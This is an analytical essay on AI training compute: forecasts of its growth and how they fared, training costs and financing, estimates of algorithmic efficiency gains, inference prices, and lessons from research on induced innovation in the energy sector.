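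They made a similar calculation for the supply of chips. They estimated, probably too generously, that 35 million AI chips went into data centres each year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would take every AI chip in the world's data centres three years. Having ten times as many chips would delay that point by only a year.

Lohn and Musser therefore expected the trend to break within two to three years. They thought growth would slow rather than stop abruptly, and that progress would depend much more on efficient algorithms and hardware, and on models built for particular applications.

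### What the measurements show

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems, where OpenAI had used 15, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. In a separate group of very large models, which began in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months, though this estimate rests on 16 models. They suggest that OpenAI found a faster rate because it fitted one line through both groups, and the jump from ordinary models to very large ones made the line steeper. They acknowledge that the data can be read in other ways.

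In 2024, Epoch AI used three times as much data to study models that were among the ten largest when they were released. Growth in their training compute slowed to about 4.2-fold a year at some point between late 2016 and mid-2019, most likely in 2018. That estimate excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, and including them lowers the later growth rate to 3.3-fold a year. Lohn (2023) also found in *Scaling AI* that a line with a bend fitted the largest models far better than a straight line.

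Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year, doubling every 5.2 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives about fivefold. On OpenAI's trend, compute would have grown more than elevenfold a year.

The difference adds up quickly. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for three models with two lines. One is Lohn and Musser's trend line, extended so that compute doubles every 3.4 months and priced at $450 per petaFLOPS-day. The other starts from GPT-3 and grows fourfold a year.

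| Model | Compute used (FLOP) | On the 3.4-month line | On the fourfold line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^24, $9 million | 3 × 10^23 (starting point) |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^27, $8 billion | 1 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 1 × 10^28, $50 billion | 4 × 10^25 |

GPT-4 used about 1/80 of the compute projected from the old trend, and Google's Gemini Ultra used about 1/200. In June 2026, the projected cost of a training run passes US GDP, and the projected compute is about 5 × 10^30 FLOP. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1/10,000 of the June 2026 projection.

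A trend of fourfold growth a year fits well, but only in hindsight. A forecaster in 2020 who distrusted OpenAI's trend would still have had a wide range of slower ones to choose from. Epoch AI calculated that data from before GPT-3 would have given growth of 3.2-fold a year for notable models in general and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. Between GPT-3 and Gemini Ultra, those rates would have produced increases of 60-fold and 900-fold, while compute actually rose about 170-fold.

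High costs were probably not the main reason for the slowdown. If growth slowed around 2018, the largest experiment at that time cost about $10 million, a two-thousandth of Carey's spending ceiling for private companies. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale them up quickly. Runs of more than about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, which took longer to build. The trend ended well before the latest date that Carey and CSET had calculated was possible, for reasons their calculations did not include.

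### How well did the CSET forecast do?

Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that growth in training compute would slow, and were right to suspect that it already had. This was the easiest part to predict, because at the old rate a training run would eventually have cost more than the entire output of the US economy. They gave no figure for the new rate, which mattered more for anyone planning ahead. Fivefold growth a year is much slower than elevenfold, but Epoch AI estimates that it has still multiplied the training compute of leading language models about 10,000-fold since 2020.

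The warning that the price of compute might rise if demand outgrew the supply of chips was partly right. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year. But supply also grew, and according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter now doubles every nine months. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute for all its operations, including serving users.

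The expected turn away from compute happened only in part. Methods did become much more efficient over these years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet did better on a range of benchmarks. In 2023, Lohn extrapolated OpenAI's own results on a programming test and estimated that a model trained for $1 trillion would solve about 91% of the problems. He noted that another system had already solved 94.4% by adapting GPT-4, which had cost about $100 million.

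This supports Lohn and Musser's view that ingenuity can achieve more than a larger budget. But developers used better methods alongside growing amounts of compute, rather than as a replacement for it. Lohn and Musser had advised governments to concentrate on attracting talented researchers rather than simply outspending rivals on compute, though today's leading companies have done both.

Lohn and Musser's forecast was least accurate about willingness to pay, though not for single training runs. They thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion on one model, and no known run has come close. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest cost about $500 million and projects that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion. Poleg's chart *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, also puts the most expensive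 run in the hundreds of millions, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. These figures spread the price of the hardware over its useful life and are quite uncertain.

The cost of a training run has also grown more slowly than the CSET trend line implied, which was eight- to tenfold a year even with cheaper chips. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and Epoch AI's current figure is 3.5-fold.

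Overall spending on AI, however, has risen sharply. In 2023 Lohn wrote that companies appeared more reluctant to increase their spending, citing the growing gaps between OpenAI's models. GPT-2 came about 250 days after GPT-1, GPT-3 about 500 days after that, and GPT-4 about 1,000 days later. His reading of the evidence was reasonable at the time, but badly wrong about what came next. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Brockman, now OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

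A forecaster who followed only the cost of final training runs would have missed most of what developers spent on compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Only about a tenth of that went on the final training of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The share was also small at two Chinese developers, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Running the models for users is an additional cost.

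### Where the money came from

Carey's ceiling of $20 billion was the entire research budget of one of the largest companies in the world. OpenAI alone now expects to spend $50 billion on compute in a year. The ceiling rose because budgets depend on what companies and investors expect to earn, and in 2018 hardly anyone was paying to use large models.

Anthropic's revenue rose from a rate of about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Investors were willing to lend against future growth even before most of that rise. In November 2025, when its revenue was still below $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a $50 billion programme of data centres and chips, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme.

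Larger companies carry some of the risk of financing AI chips. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy chips that Anthropic will lease for five years, and the chip designer Broadcom agreed to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term.

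Falling prices have not reduced spending either. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the cost of a given amount of computation was dropping quickly, but usage was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. It forecast that the largest cloud companies would make nearly $700 billion of capital investments in AI during the year. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry is nearly $1 trillion a year, or about 3% of US GDP.

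Lohn and Musser cited the Apollo programme as an example of an enormous public expense, which they put at 2.2% of GDP a year. That figure looks too high, since Carey's numbers for the whole of NASA in its peak year ($4.5 billion out of a GDP of $815 billion) give about 0.55%. No single model costs nearly as much as Apollo did, but the AI industry as a whole now invests more relative to US GDP, by either figure.

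This growth in spending drove much of the growth in compute, since a dollar bought only about 1.35 times as much compute each year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). Epoch AI attributes the growth in compute since 2018 to training runs that each year used 1.7 times as many chips, lasted 1.5 times as long, and ran on chips 1.4 times as fast.

Garfinkel was therefore right that compute could not keep growing at the rate OpenAI had measured. His expectation of an underwhelming result has proved less accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems could handle only software tasks of a few seconds in 2019, but have since become able to complete half-hour tasks about 80% of the time. However, he had assumed no major changes to the status quo, and a large rise in revenue and investment is arguably such a change.

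Rising costs can lead companies to spend less, as Lohn expected in 2023, or to spend much more if they think the next model will earn the money back. Both have happened in deep learning, and the current rise in spending could reverse. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the investments of five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that companies may cut their spending sharply if the investments fail to bring in revenue.

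When costs grow this fast, even a much higher spending ceiling is reached only a few years later. At 3.5-fold growth a year, the cost of a $500 million training run would reach Carey's $20 billion in about three years. Only three years after that, it would reach $1 trillion, about as much as the whole industry now invests in a year.

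## How fast have methods become more efficient?

Larger budgets paid for much of the growth in training compute, but developers also learned to get more out of each operation. Researchers can't observe this algorithmic progress directly, so they infer it from how much compute different models needed. Their central estimates of the gain range from 1.7-fold to ninefold a year. The estimates differ partly because researchers measured different things, and partly because compute grew while methods improved, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

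### Holding performance fixed

The most direct way to measure efficiency gains is to fix a level of performance and find the least compute that reaches it at each date. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's performance on ImageNet, where its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the photographs. They trained later networks from public code, with few adjustments, and counted the operations each one needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months, a 1.7-fold gain a year. Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same period.

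Most of the gain came from learning in fewer passes through the training photographs. AlexNet needed 22 times as many passes as EfficientNet-b0, and each pass took twice as much compute.

This method needs no statistical model, but small choices affect the result. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and counting only those would reduce the efficiency gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which often made the newer networks look two to four times as efficient.

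They found faster progress on other tasks. In machine translation, a Transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 1/61 of the compute, so the compute needed had halved every six months. They had only a handful of such comparisons, all from tasks that had attracted heavy investment and improved greatly. They still thought the 44-fold estimate for image recognition was probably too low, because it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. Nobody knows how much compute the methods of 2011 would have needed to match AlexNet.

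Estimates of progress also depend on the level of performance chosen as the target. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out that an old method can reach an easy target with a bit more compute but may never reach a hard one, so a hard target makes progress look enormous. They estimate that the compute needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for 60%, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every three weeks for 88%, which was close to the best results of the time. Most of this tenfold variation comes from the step between 84% and 88%, so such estimates are least reliable near the record, where forecasters most want to use them.

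Erdil and Besiroglu found faster progress than Hernandez and Brown. The choice of target doesn't fully explain the difference, since AlexNet's accuracy on the same measure was about 63%. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that old networks also benefit from being rebuilt with modern software, which would hide some of the progress.

### Fitting compute and time together

A regression can use models at every level of performance. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one to 124 image-recognition models, based on data that Thompson and colleagues had collected. Its main equation is:

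effective compute (as a logarithm) = a + b × (year − 2012) + c × log(compute)

Here a is the starting level, c is the effect of more compute in a given year, and b is the effect of a later year at a given amount of compute. Accuracy rises with effective compute along an S-shaped curve. A second equation of the same form covers the amount of training data, but its time effect was small and statistically insignificant.

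One year of better methods adds b to the total. Compute adds the same amount when its logarithm rises by b/c, so a year of progress has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(b/c). Erdil and Besiroglu estimated b at 0.159 and c at 0.154, which gives a multiplier of about 2.8. When they repeated the estimate on random resamples of their data, the compute needed for the same performance halved every nine months on average, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months, or a 1.4-fold to tenfold gain a year. They assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate a separate one for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant.

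Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2024. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla paper and let each part of the loss shrink over time:

loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−α′t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β′t)

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a reference date. E is the lowest loss any model can reach, though the preferred version of the equation omits it because the data could not determine its value. The second term is the loss due to finite model size, and the third is the loss due to finite data. The exponents α and β describe how fast these losses fall as N and D grow, while α′ and β′ describe how fast they fall over time if N and D are fixed. Dividing β′ by β gives the yearly growth rate of effective data, and α′ / α gives the same for parameters. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, the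 growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two rates.

Ho and colleagues fitted about 90 versions of the equation to data from 231 models from 2012 to 2023, and chose one that predicted loss well for models left out of the fit. In that version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency each year. They found no strong evidence of a lasting speedup or slowdown in progress after any of the dates they tested, but their test could have missed a moderate one.

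At about this rate, efficiency would have grown 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues were cautious about that number because no comparison in their data showed even a 10,000-fold gain. They also noted that some innovations might help only at large scale and others might stop helping there.

### Two causes that rose together

Both regressions have to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time, which is hard because compute grew in almost every year they cover. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 6 points a year while compute grows fourfold, which is two doublings. The scores would fit equally well whether each doubling of compute adds 1 point or 2. If it adds 1 point, compute explains 2 of the 6 points and better methods explain the other 4, so each year's improvement in methods is equivalent to four doublings of compute, or 16 times as much. If it adds 2 points, methods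 explain only 2 of the 6 points, and each year's improvement is equivalent to just one doubling.

If compute had grown at exactly the same rate throughout, no amount of data would be enough to separate its effect from that of better methods. In practice, some models are larger or smaller than is usual for their year, and a regression relies on these exceptions, which may be unusual in other ways too.

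Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, examines one way regression estimates of this progress can be wrong. Developers choose how much data and compute to use, often after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, it overestimates progress.

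Whitfill simulated both cases with the dates and dataset sizes that Ho and colleagues used, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated only 16.5% a year when the correlation between the amount of data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on the simulation's assumption about how much methods differ between developers, but the error is large enough to matter.

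One comparison suggests the published rate is too high. Controlled experiments had put the exponent for data at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Their yearly rate has this exponent in the denominator, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. Correcting the whole equation by that factor would lengthen the halving time from 8.4 months to more than six years. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the studies differ in many other ways. Six years also seems implausibly long given direct comparisons like the one in translation, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years. But Whitfill's general point still holds for almost any study that infers progress from models that developers chose to build.

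A forecaster can reduce the problem by estimating the effect of compute from models that share a training recipe. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues did this with three families of Llama models from Meta, each with four models of different sizes. They wrote the capability score of a model as:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Models in the same family use the same methods, so the slope of each family's line gives k. The three slopes averaged 0.168, and this value of k was used to calculate b, the quality of the methods, for all the other models. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of progress in methods had the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Among the models with the best methods for their date, whether or not they were the most capable, a year of progress had the same effect as about nine times the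 compute.

This design is better, but it uses only 12 models. The estimated gain is about fivefold a year for the first Llama family, fourfold for the second and 20-fold for Llama 3.1. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it, so their full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

The higher central estimate does not necessarily contradict the 2024 estimate, which covered only pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Benchmark scores also reflect later improvements, including the training of reasoning models.

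| Study | What improved | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition at AlexNet's level | 1.7× | not given |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition at all levels | 2.5× | 1.4–10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models | 2.7× | 1.8–6.4× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the best methods | 9× | 3–40× |

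These differences have a large effect on forecasts. For example, a target might need 512 times today's compute with today's methods. If physical compute stays constant and methods become 1.7 times as efficient each year, researchers could reach the target in about 12 years. It would take just over six years if efficiency grew 2.7-fold a year, and three and a half if it grew sixfold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, found a similar sensitivity when modeling whether AI systems that do AI research could keep speeding up progress without extra compute. They did so in 49% of all simulations, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The rate of efficiency gains influenced the result more than any other input, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

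### Gains that depend on scale

All the rates in the table are based on the assumption that a better method is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. Erdil and Besiroglu had doubts about this, citing an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision Transformer only as much compute as a network from 1989 had used. It performed poorly, although large vision Transformers were among the best models when he ran the experiment.

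Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by measuring the contribution of each part. They first ran ablation experiments, replacing individual components of a small modern Transformer with older versions and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes since the LSTM predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold improvement.

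Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three innovations they had not tested. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, improve efficiency by a factor of about 2, better training data by about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens by about 1.6. Together with the innovations they had tested, this gives a 76-fold gain, nearly 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

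They found that most of the missing gain came from the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grew with scale. The loss above its floor scaled as compute to the power of −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. At these rates, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. Without its newer components, the Transformer had an exponent of −0.089, so those components appear to help about equally at every scale.

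Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for compute budgets in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers increased efficiency 352-fold. The change from Kaplan's balance of model size and data to Chinchilla's increased it another 3.7-fold, and this gain also grows with scale across the budgets of recent models. Everything else they counted contributed a factor of about 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the total are calculated from logarithms. The move to Transformers accounts for log(352)/log(3,360), or 72%, and the new balance of size and data brings the combined share to 88%.

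A developer working at 10^16 FLOP would have gained far less from the same inventions, perhaps 20-fold over the whole period. That is about 1.3-fold a year, slower than Moore's law.

These results cast doubt on the idea that efficiency improves at a smooth yearly rate. Compute budgets for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with them. Researchers who compare each year's models with an LSTM will therefore find steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody has invented a better method since the Transformer.

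Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline, using a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that differ only in size, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but they are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero. Both rates are correct, but only the second applies to developers who already use Transformers.

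*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case. Economists usually calculate the quality of methods, A, by dividing capability, C, by training compute, T. Suppose that C is actually min(A, T) × T, so better methods help only if there is enough compute to use them. When A exceeds T, C divided by T equals T. Researchers would then report that methods were improving exactly as fast as compute was growing, whatever the true rate of improvement.

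Gundlach and colleagues' own total is very uncertain. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and they extended lines fitted at around 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP to about 100,000 times more compute. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, with the loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, would put the total gain anywhere from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, a range that includes the original estimate of 22,000. Few researchers have tried to find the best way to train large LSTMs, so better settings might also narrow the gap.

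Gundlach and colleagues also left data and tokenizers out of the total used to calculate the Transformer's 72% share, because the published estimates were too uncertain. Including them at the values used for small models would lower that share to about 60%.

By contrast, Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the Transformer was worth only a 7.2-fold increase in compute, about a fifth of all progress on a logarithmic scale. But their equation allowed the Transformer to lower the loss only by a fixed percentage, so they could not have detected an advantage that grows with scale. The experiments are better evidence on whether the advantage grows, but they don't establish its size at 10^22 FLOP, because nobody has trained an LSTM with that much compute for comparison.

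Forecasters can still use an average such as 2.7-fold a year to describe recent efficiency gains in leading models. Multiplying that rate by a separate forecast of compute is much riskier, because part of the measured gain occurred only because compute was growing.

### The price of using a model

Prices for using AI models have generally fallen faster than training has become more efficient. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

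Other estimates vary widely. The same study cites earlier work by Epoch AI, in which prices fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. As with the ImageNet thresholds, the rate depended heavily on which level of performance researchers chose. Another study it cites found that prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

These figures measure the price of inference, which means running a finished model, rather than the number of operations it takes. Prices also fall when chips get cheaper, providers use them more fully, or competition lowers profits. A developer can also make inference cheaper by spending more on training, since a small model trained for longer can match a larger one and costs less to run. Lu cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-3.5 on a general knowledge test over two years, which is about four halvings a year. The AlexNet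 comparison gives only three quarters of a halving a year, but Lu notes that the two rates are not directly comparable.

The cost of training can also fall faster than the number of operations it requires. Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of ResNet-50, a later image-recognition network, had fallen 10-fold. Entrants in DawnBench, a public contest, cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Cheaper computing and better use of the chips contributed to the difference.

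Adjusting for cheaper hardware brings the rates closer together. Tadepalli estimates that better methods cut inference prices about 3.2-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 6.8. This is close to the 2.7-fold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training. The match only weakly supports either figure, because a method that makes a model cheaper to run may not make it cheaper to train. Hernandez and Brown did find similar rates in image recognition, where the compute needed to match AlexNet's performance halved every 15 months for inference and every 16 months for training, though they had few data points for inference.

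A forecaster who assumed that training costs fall as fast as inference prices would probably be too optimistic. If costs fell tenfold a year, a target that needs 512 times today's compute would cost as much to reach as a present-day training run after about 2.7 years. If methods became 2.7 times more efficient and chips 1.5 times cheaper each year, it would take about four and a half years.

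## Do rising costs make researchers look for cheaper methods?

Methods became more efficient in the same years that training runs became more expensive, and forecasters need to know whether the expense caused the gains. If it did, efficiency may improve faster as costs rise further, and a line fitted to past data would then overstate what future results cost. If researchers would have found the same methods anyway, the past trend already includes those gains, and rising costs won't speed them up. Economists have studied this question in other industries, where they have better data.

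### The theory

The economist John Hicks proposed the induced innovation hypothesis in 1932. He claimed that a change in the relative prices of inputs encourages people to invent ways of using less of whichever input "has become relatively expensive" (quoted in Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, 1999, *The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change*).

People can also use less of an expensive input without inventing anything. When electricity prices rise, a household can run its air conditioner less or replace it with a more efficient model already on sale. Hicks claims that higher prices will also lead to models that nobody previously knew how to build. In deep learning, a lab can train a smaller model, adopt an efficient method that others have published, or discover a new one. All three reduce the lab's costs, but only the discovery adds to what the field can do.

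Acemoglu (2002), in *Directed Technical Change*, sets out a model in which two forces pull invention in opposite directions. Under the price effect, a scarce input is expensive, so inventors gain more from making it go further. Under the market size effect, an invention is worth more when there is a lot of the input to use it with, which favours abundant inputs. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily people can replace one input with another. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. For a given state of technology, the relative reward for making an input more productive is proportional to:

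(quantity of this input / quantity of the other input)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose the ratio of compute to researchers' labour halves. If σ is 0.5, the two are complements and the exponent is −1, so the reward for making compute more productive doubles. If σ is 2, they are substitutes and the exponent is 0.5, so the reward falls by about 30%. Scarcity therefore encourages compute-saving inventions only when labour cannot easily replace compute.

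Deep learning doesn't fit Hicks's hypothesis well, because the price of an operation has usually fallen. Total costs rose because developers used far more operations. On price alone, the hypothesis would predict less interest in saving compute. The market size effect is a better reason to expect more interest. A method that saves 10% of the compute is worth $1 million on a $10 million training run and $50 million on a $500 million run. But this incentive stops growing if budgets freeze. A rise in chip prices would strengthen the price effect, even though developers would buy fewer chips.

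### What happened when energy became expensive

The energy crises of the 1970s were a good test because prices rose for reasons that had little to do with inventors. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994. He measured each energy technology's share of all successful domestic patent applications, so that changes in patent law affecting every field would largely cancel out. He also used citations between patents to measure how much useful earlier work inventors could build on.

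Popp estimated that the long-run elasticity of energy patenting with respect to energy prices was 0.354, according to his later review, *Lessons From Patents* (2003). At that elasticity, a 10% rise in prices increases patenting by about 3.5%, and a doubling increases it by about 28%. More than half of this response came within five years. Solar energy patents rose especially quickly, from 10 in 1972 to 218 in 1975.

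Patenting in most of the technologies peaked in the late 1970s, although energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this early decline to diminishing returns within each field. Inventors became less likely to cite newer energy patents, which suggests that these patents offered less to build on. When he replaced his measure of existing knowledge with a simple time trend, the estimated effect of prices turned negative, so a regression on calendar dates can miss a response to incentives.

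Some of the early patents may not have come from new research. In a draft of the study, Popp (1999) suggested that inventors took existing ideas "off the shelf" once high prices made them worth selling. In related work, Popp estimated that new inventions accounted for about a third of the change in energy use after a price change, and that the rest came from replacing energy with other inputs.

Popp also criticised a climate forecast that assumed alternatives to fossil fuels would keep developing at their historical rate. Much of the progress in solar energy and similar technologies had come while energy was expensive, so the same rate might not continue without that incentive. Forecasts that extend recent gains in AI efficiency have the same weakness if cost pressure helped produce those gains.

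Newell and colleagues collected data on 1,425 air conditioners and gas water heaters, mostly from Sears catalogues between 1958 and 1993, and estimated how the cost of making each product depended on its energy use, capacity and other features. This let them separate three kinds of change: manufacturers learning to make products that are both cheaper and more efficient, finding ways to save energy at a smaller extra cost, and selling more of the efficient models they already know how to make.

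Energy prices had no clear effect on the overall rate of innovation. They affected its direction for air conditioners but not for water heaters. For room air conditioners, a 10% rise in electricity prices reduced the extra manufacturing cost of saving energy by about a tenth. Prices also changed which models manufacturers offered. Overall, a 10% rise in energy prices increased the average efficiency of the models on sale by about 9% for room air conditioners, 7% for central air conditioners and 1% for water heaters.

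| Product | Gain in energy efficiency, 1973–1993 | Share due to energy prices | Share due to efficiency standards | Share due to neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room air conditioners | 30% | 28% | 24% | 43% |
| Central air conditioners (to 1988) | 59% | 27% | not studied | 62% |
| Gas water heaters | 11% | 46% | 68% | −10% |

The shares don't add up to 100% because the effects in the statistical model are not additive. Much of the improvement in air conditioners had nothing to do with prices or regulation, though Newell and colleagues note that government-funded research and other incentives may explain part of it.

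The response to energy prices also depended on information about energy use. For room air conditioners, the response was close to zero until manufacturers had to label their products' energy use, although other changes at the time may have contributed to the increase. Researchers may likewise give little thought to how much compute a method uses when most papers don't report it.

In *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) followed individual inventors as natural gas prices changed. They estimate that a rise in gas prices equivalent to the social cost of carbon would increase clean energy patents by about a third. But the inventors were highly specialised, and very few patented both clean and dirty technologies. If AI researchers are as specialised, a lab that suddenly needs cheaper methods can't simply reassign all its researchers to finding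 them.

The energy studies therefore support a limited form of Hicks's hypothesis. Prices can redirect invention within a few years, but the effect is moderate, varies between technologies and can fade while prices are still rising.

### Three ways to save compute

Nobody has measured how much rising costs cause deep learning researchers to look for cheaper methods, rather than just coinciding with that search. A rougher test is to look at why researchers developed the methods that save the most compute.

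Balancing model size and data saves compute because, for a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on less text. If the model is much too large for its data, extra parameters hardly reduce the loss, while the shortage of text keeps it high.

GPT-3 and Gopher each trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter, while Chinchilla trained on 20 per parameter. For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained Chinchilla, recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times. They attributed part of the disagreement to Kaplan and colleagues' use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate regardless of the length of training, which made shorter runs perform worse than they could have.

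Hoffmann and colleagues gave cost as part of their motive for the Chinchilla study. They wrote that training large models takes a great deal of compute and energy, and that developers can usually train their largest models only once, so they need to choose the right size in advance. But the study treated the budget as fixed and asked how to train the best model with it.

Developers have since moved away from the Chinchilla ratio to save on running costs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small models that developers train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which takes more training compute than is needed to reach the same performance. A forecaster who looks only at training would see efficiency getting worse, even though the total cost of serving many users may be falling.

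Mixture-of-experts layers save compute by using only part of the network at a time. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, built layers with up to thousands of small networks, called experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each word. The output of a layer is:

y = G₁(x) × E₁(x) + G₂(x) × E₂(x) + … + Gₙ(x) × Eₙ(x)

Here x is the input, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and Gᵢ(x) is the weight the gating network gives that output. Most weights are exactly zero, so the computer can skip the experts with zero weight. The model can therefore have many more parameters without a proportional increase in computation.

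On a standard language test, one such model slightly outperformed the best previously published model after the same number of passes through the data, with 6% of the operations per word. It trained in 15 hours on 16 processors, while the earlier model took 59 hours on 32. Processor time fell about eightfold, less than the 17-fold drop in operations per word, partly because the new model used its processors less efficiently.

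Shazeer and colleagues described cost pressure most explicitly. They wrote that training costs grow roughly with the square of scale when developers enlarge the model and the dataset together, and that advances in computing "fall short of meeting such demand".

Lower-precision arithmetic stores numbers with fewer bits, so each operation takes less memory and time. In *Mixed Precision Training*, Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017) used 16 bits instead of 32, which nearly halved the memory needed and sped up the arithmetic on recent chips. Rounding can erase the tiny adjustments that a network learns from, so they kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters, scaled up small values before rounding, and added up the results of 16-bit multiplications in 32 bits. Their reason, similar to that of Shazeer and colleagues, was that larger networks tend to be more accurate but need more memory and compute.

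Researchers have since reduced precision further. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens with 4-bit arithmetic. Its loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version. But the speedup can be much smaller than the reduction in bits suggests. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that training was only about 20% faster than with 16 bits, because some of the calculations did not use the 4-bit format.

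Lower precision doesn't change the number of operations, so it doesn't count as algorithmic progress when researchers measure compute in FLOP. Lu similarly distinguishes the work a model requires from the time, power and hardware needed to do it. A forecaster who includes faster low-precision chips in the price of compute would count the same gain twice by also treating lower precision as a better method.

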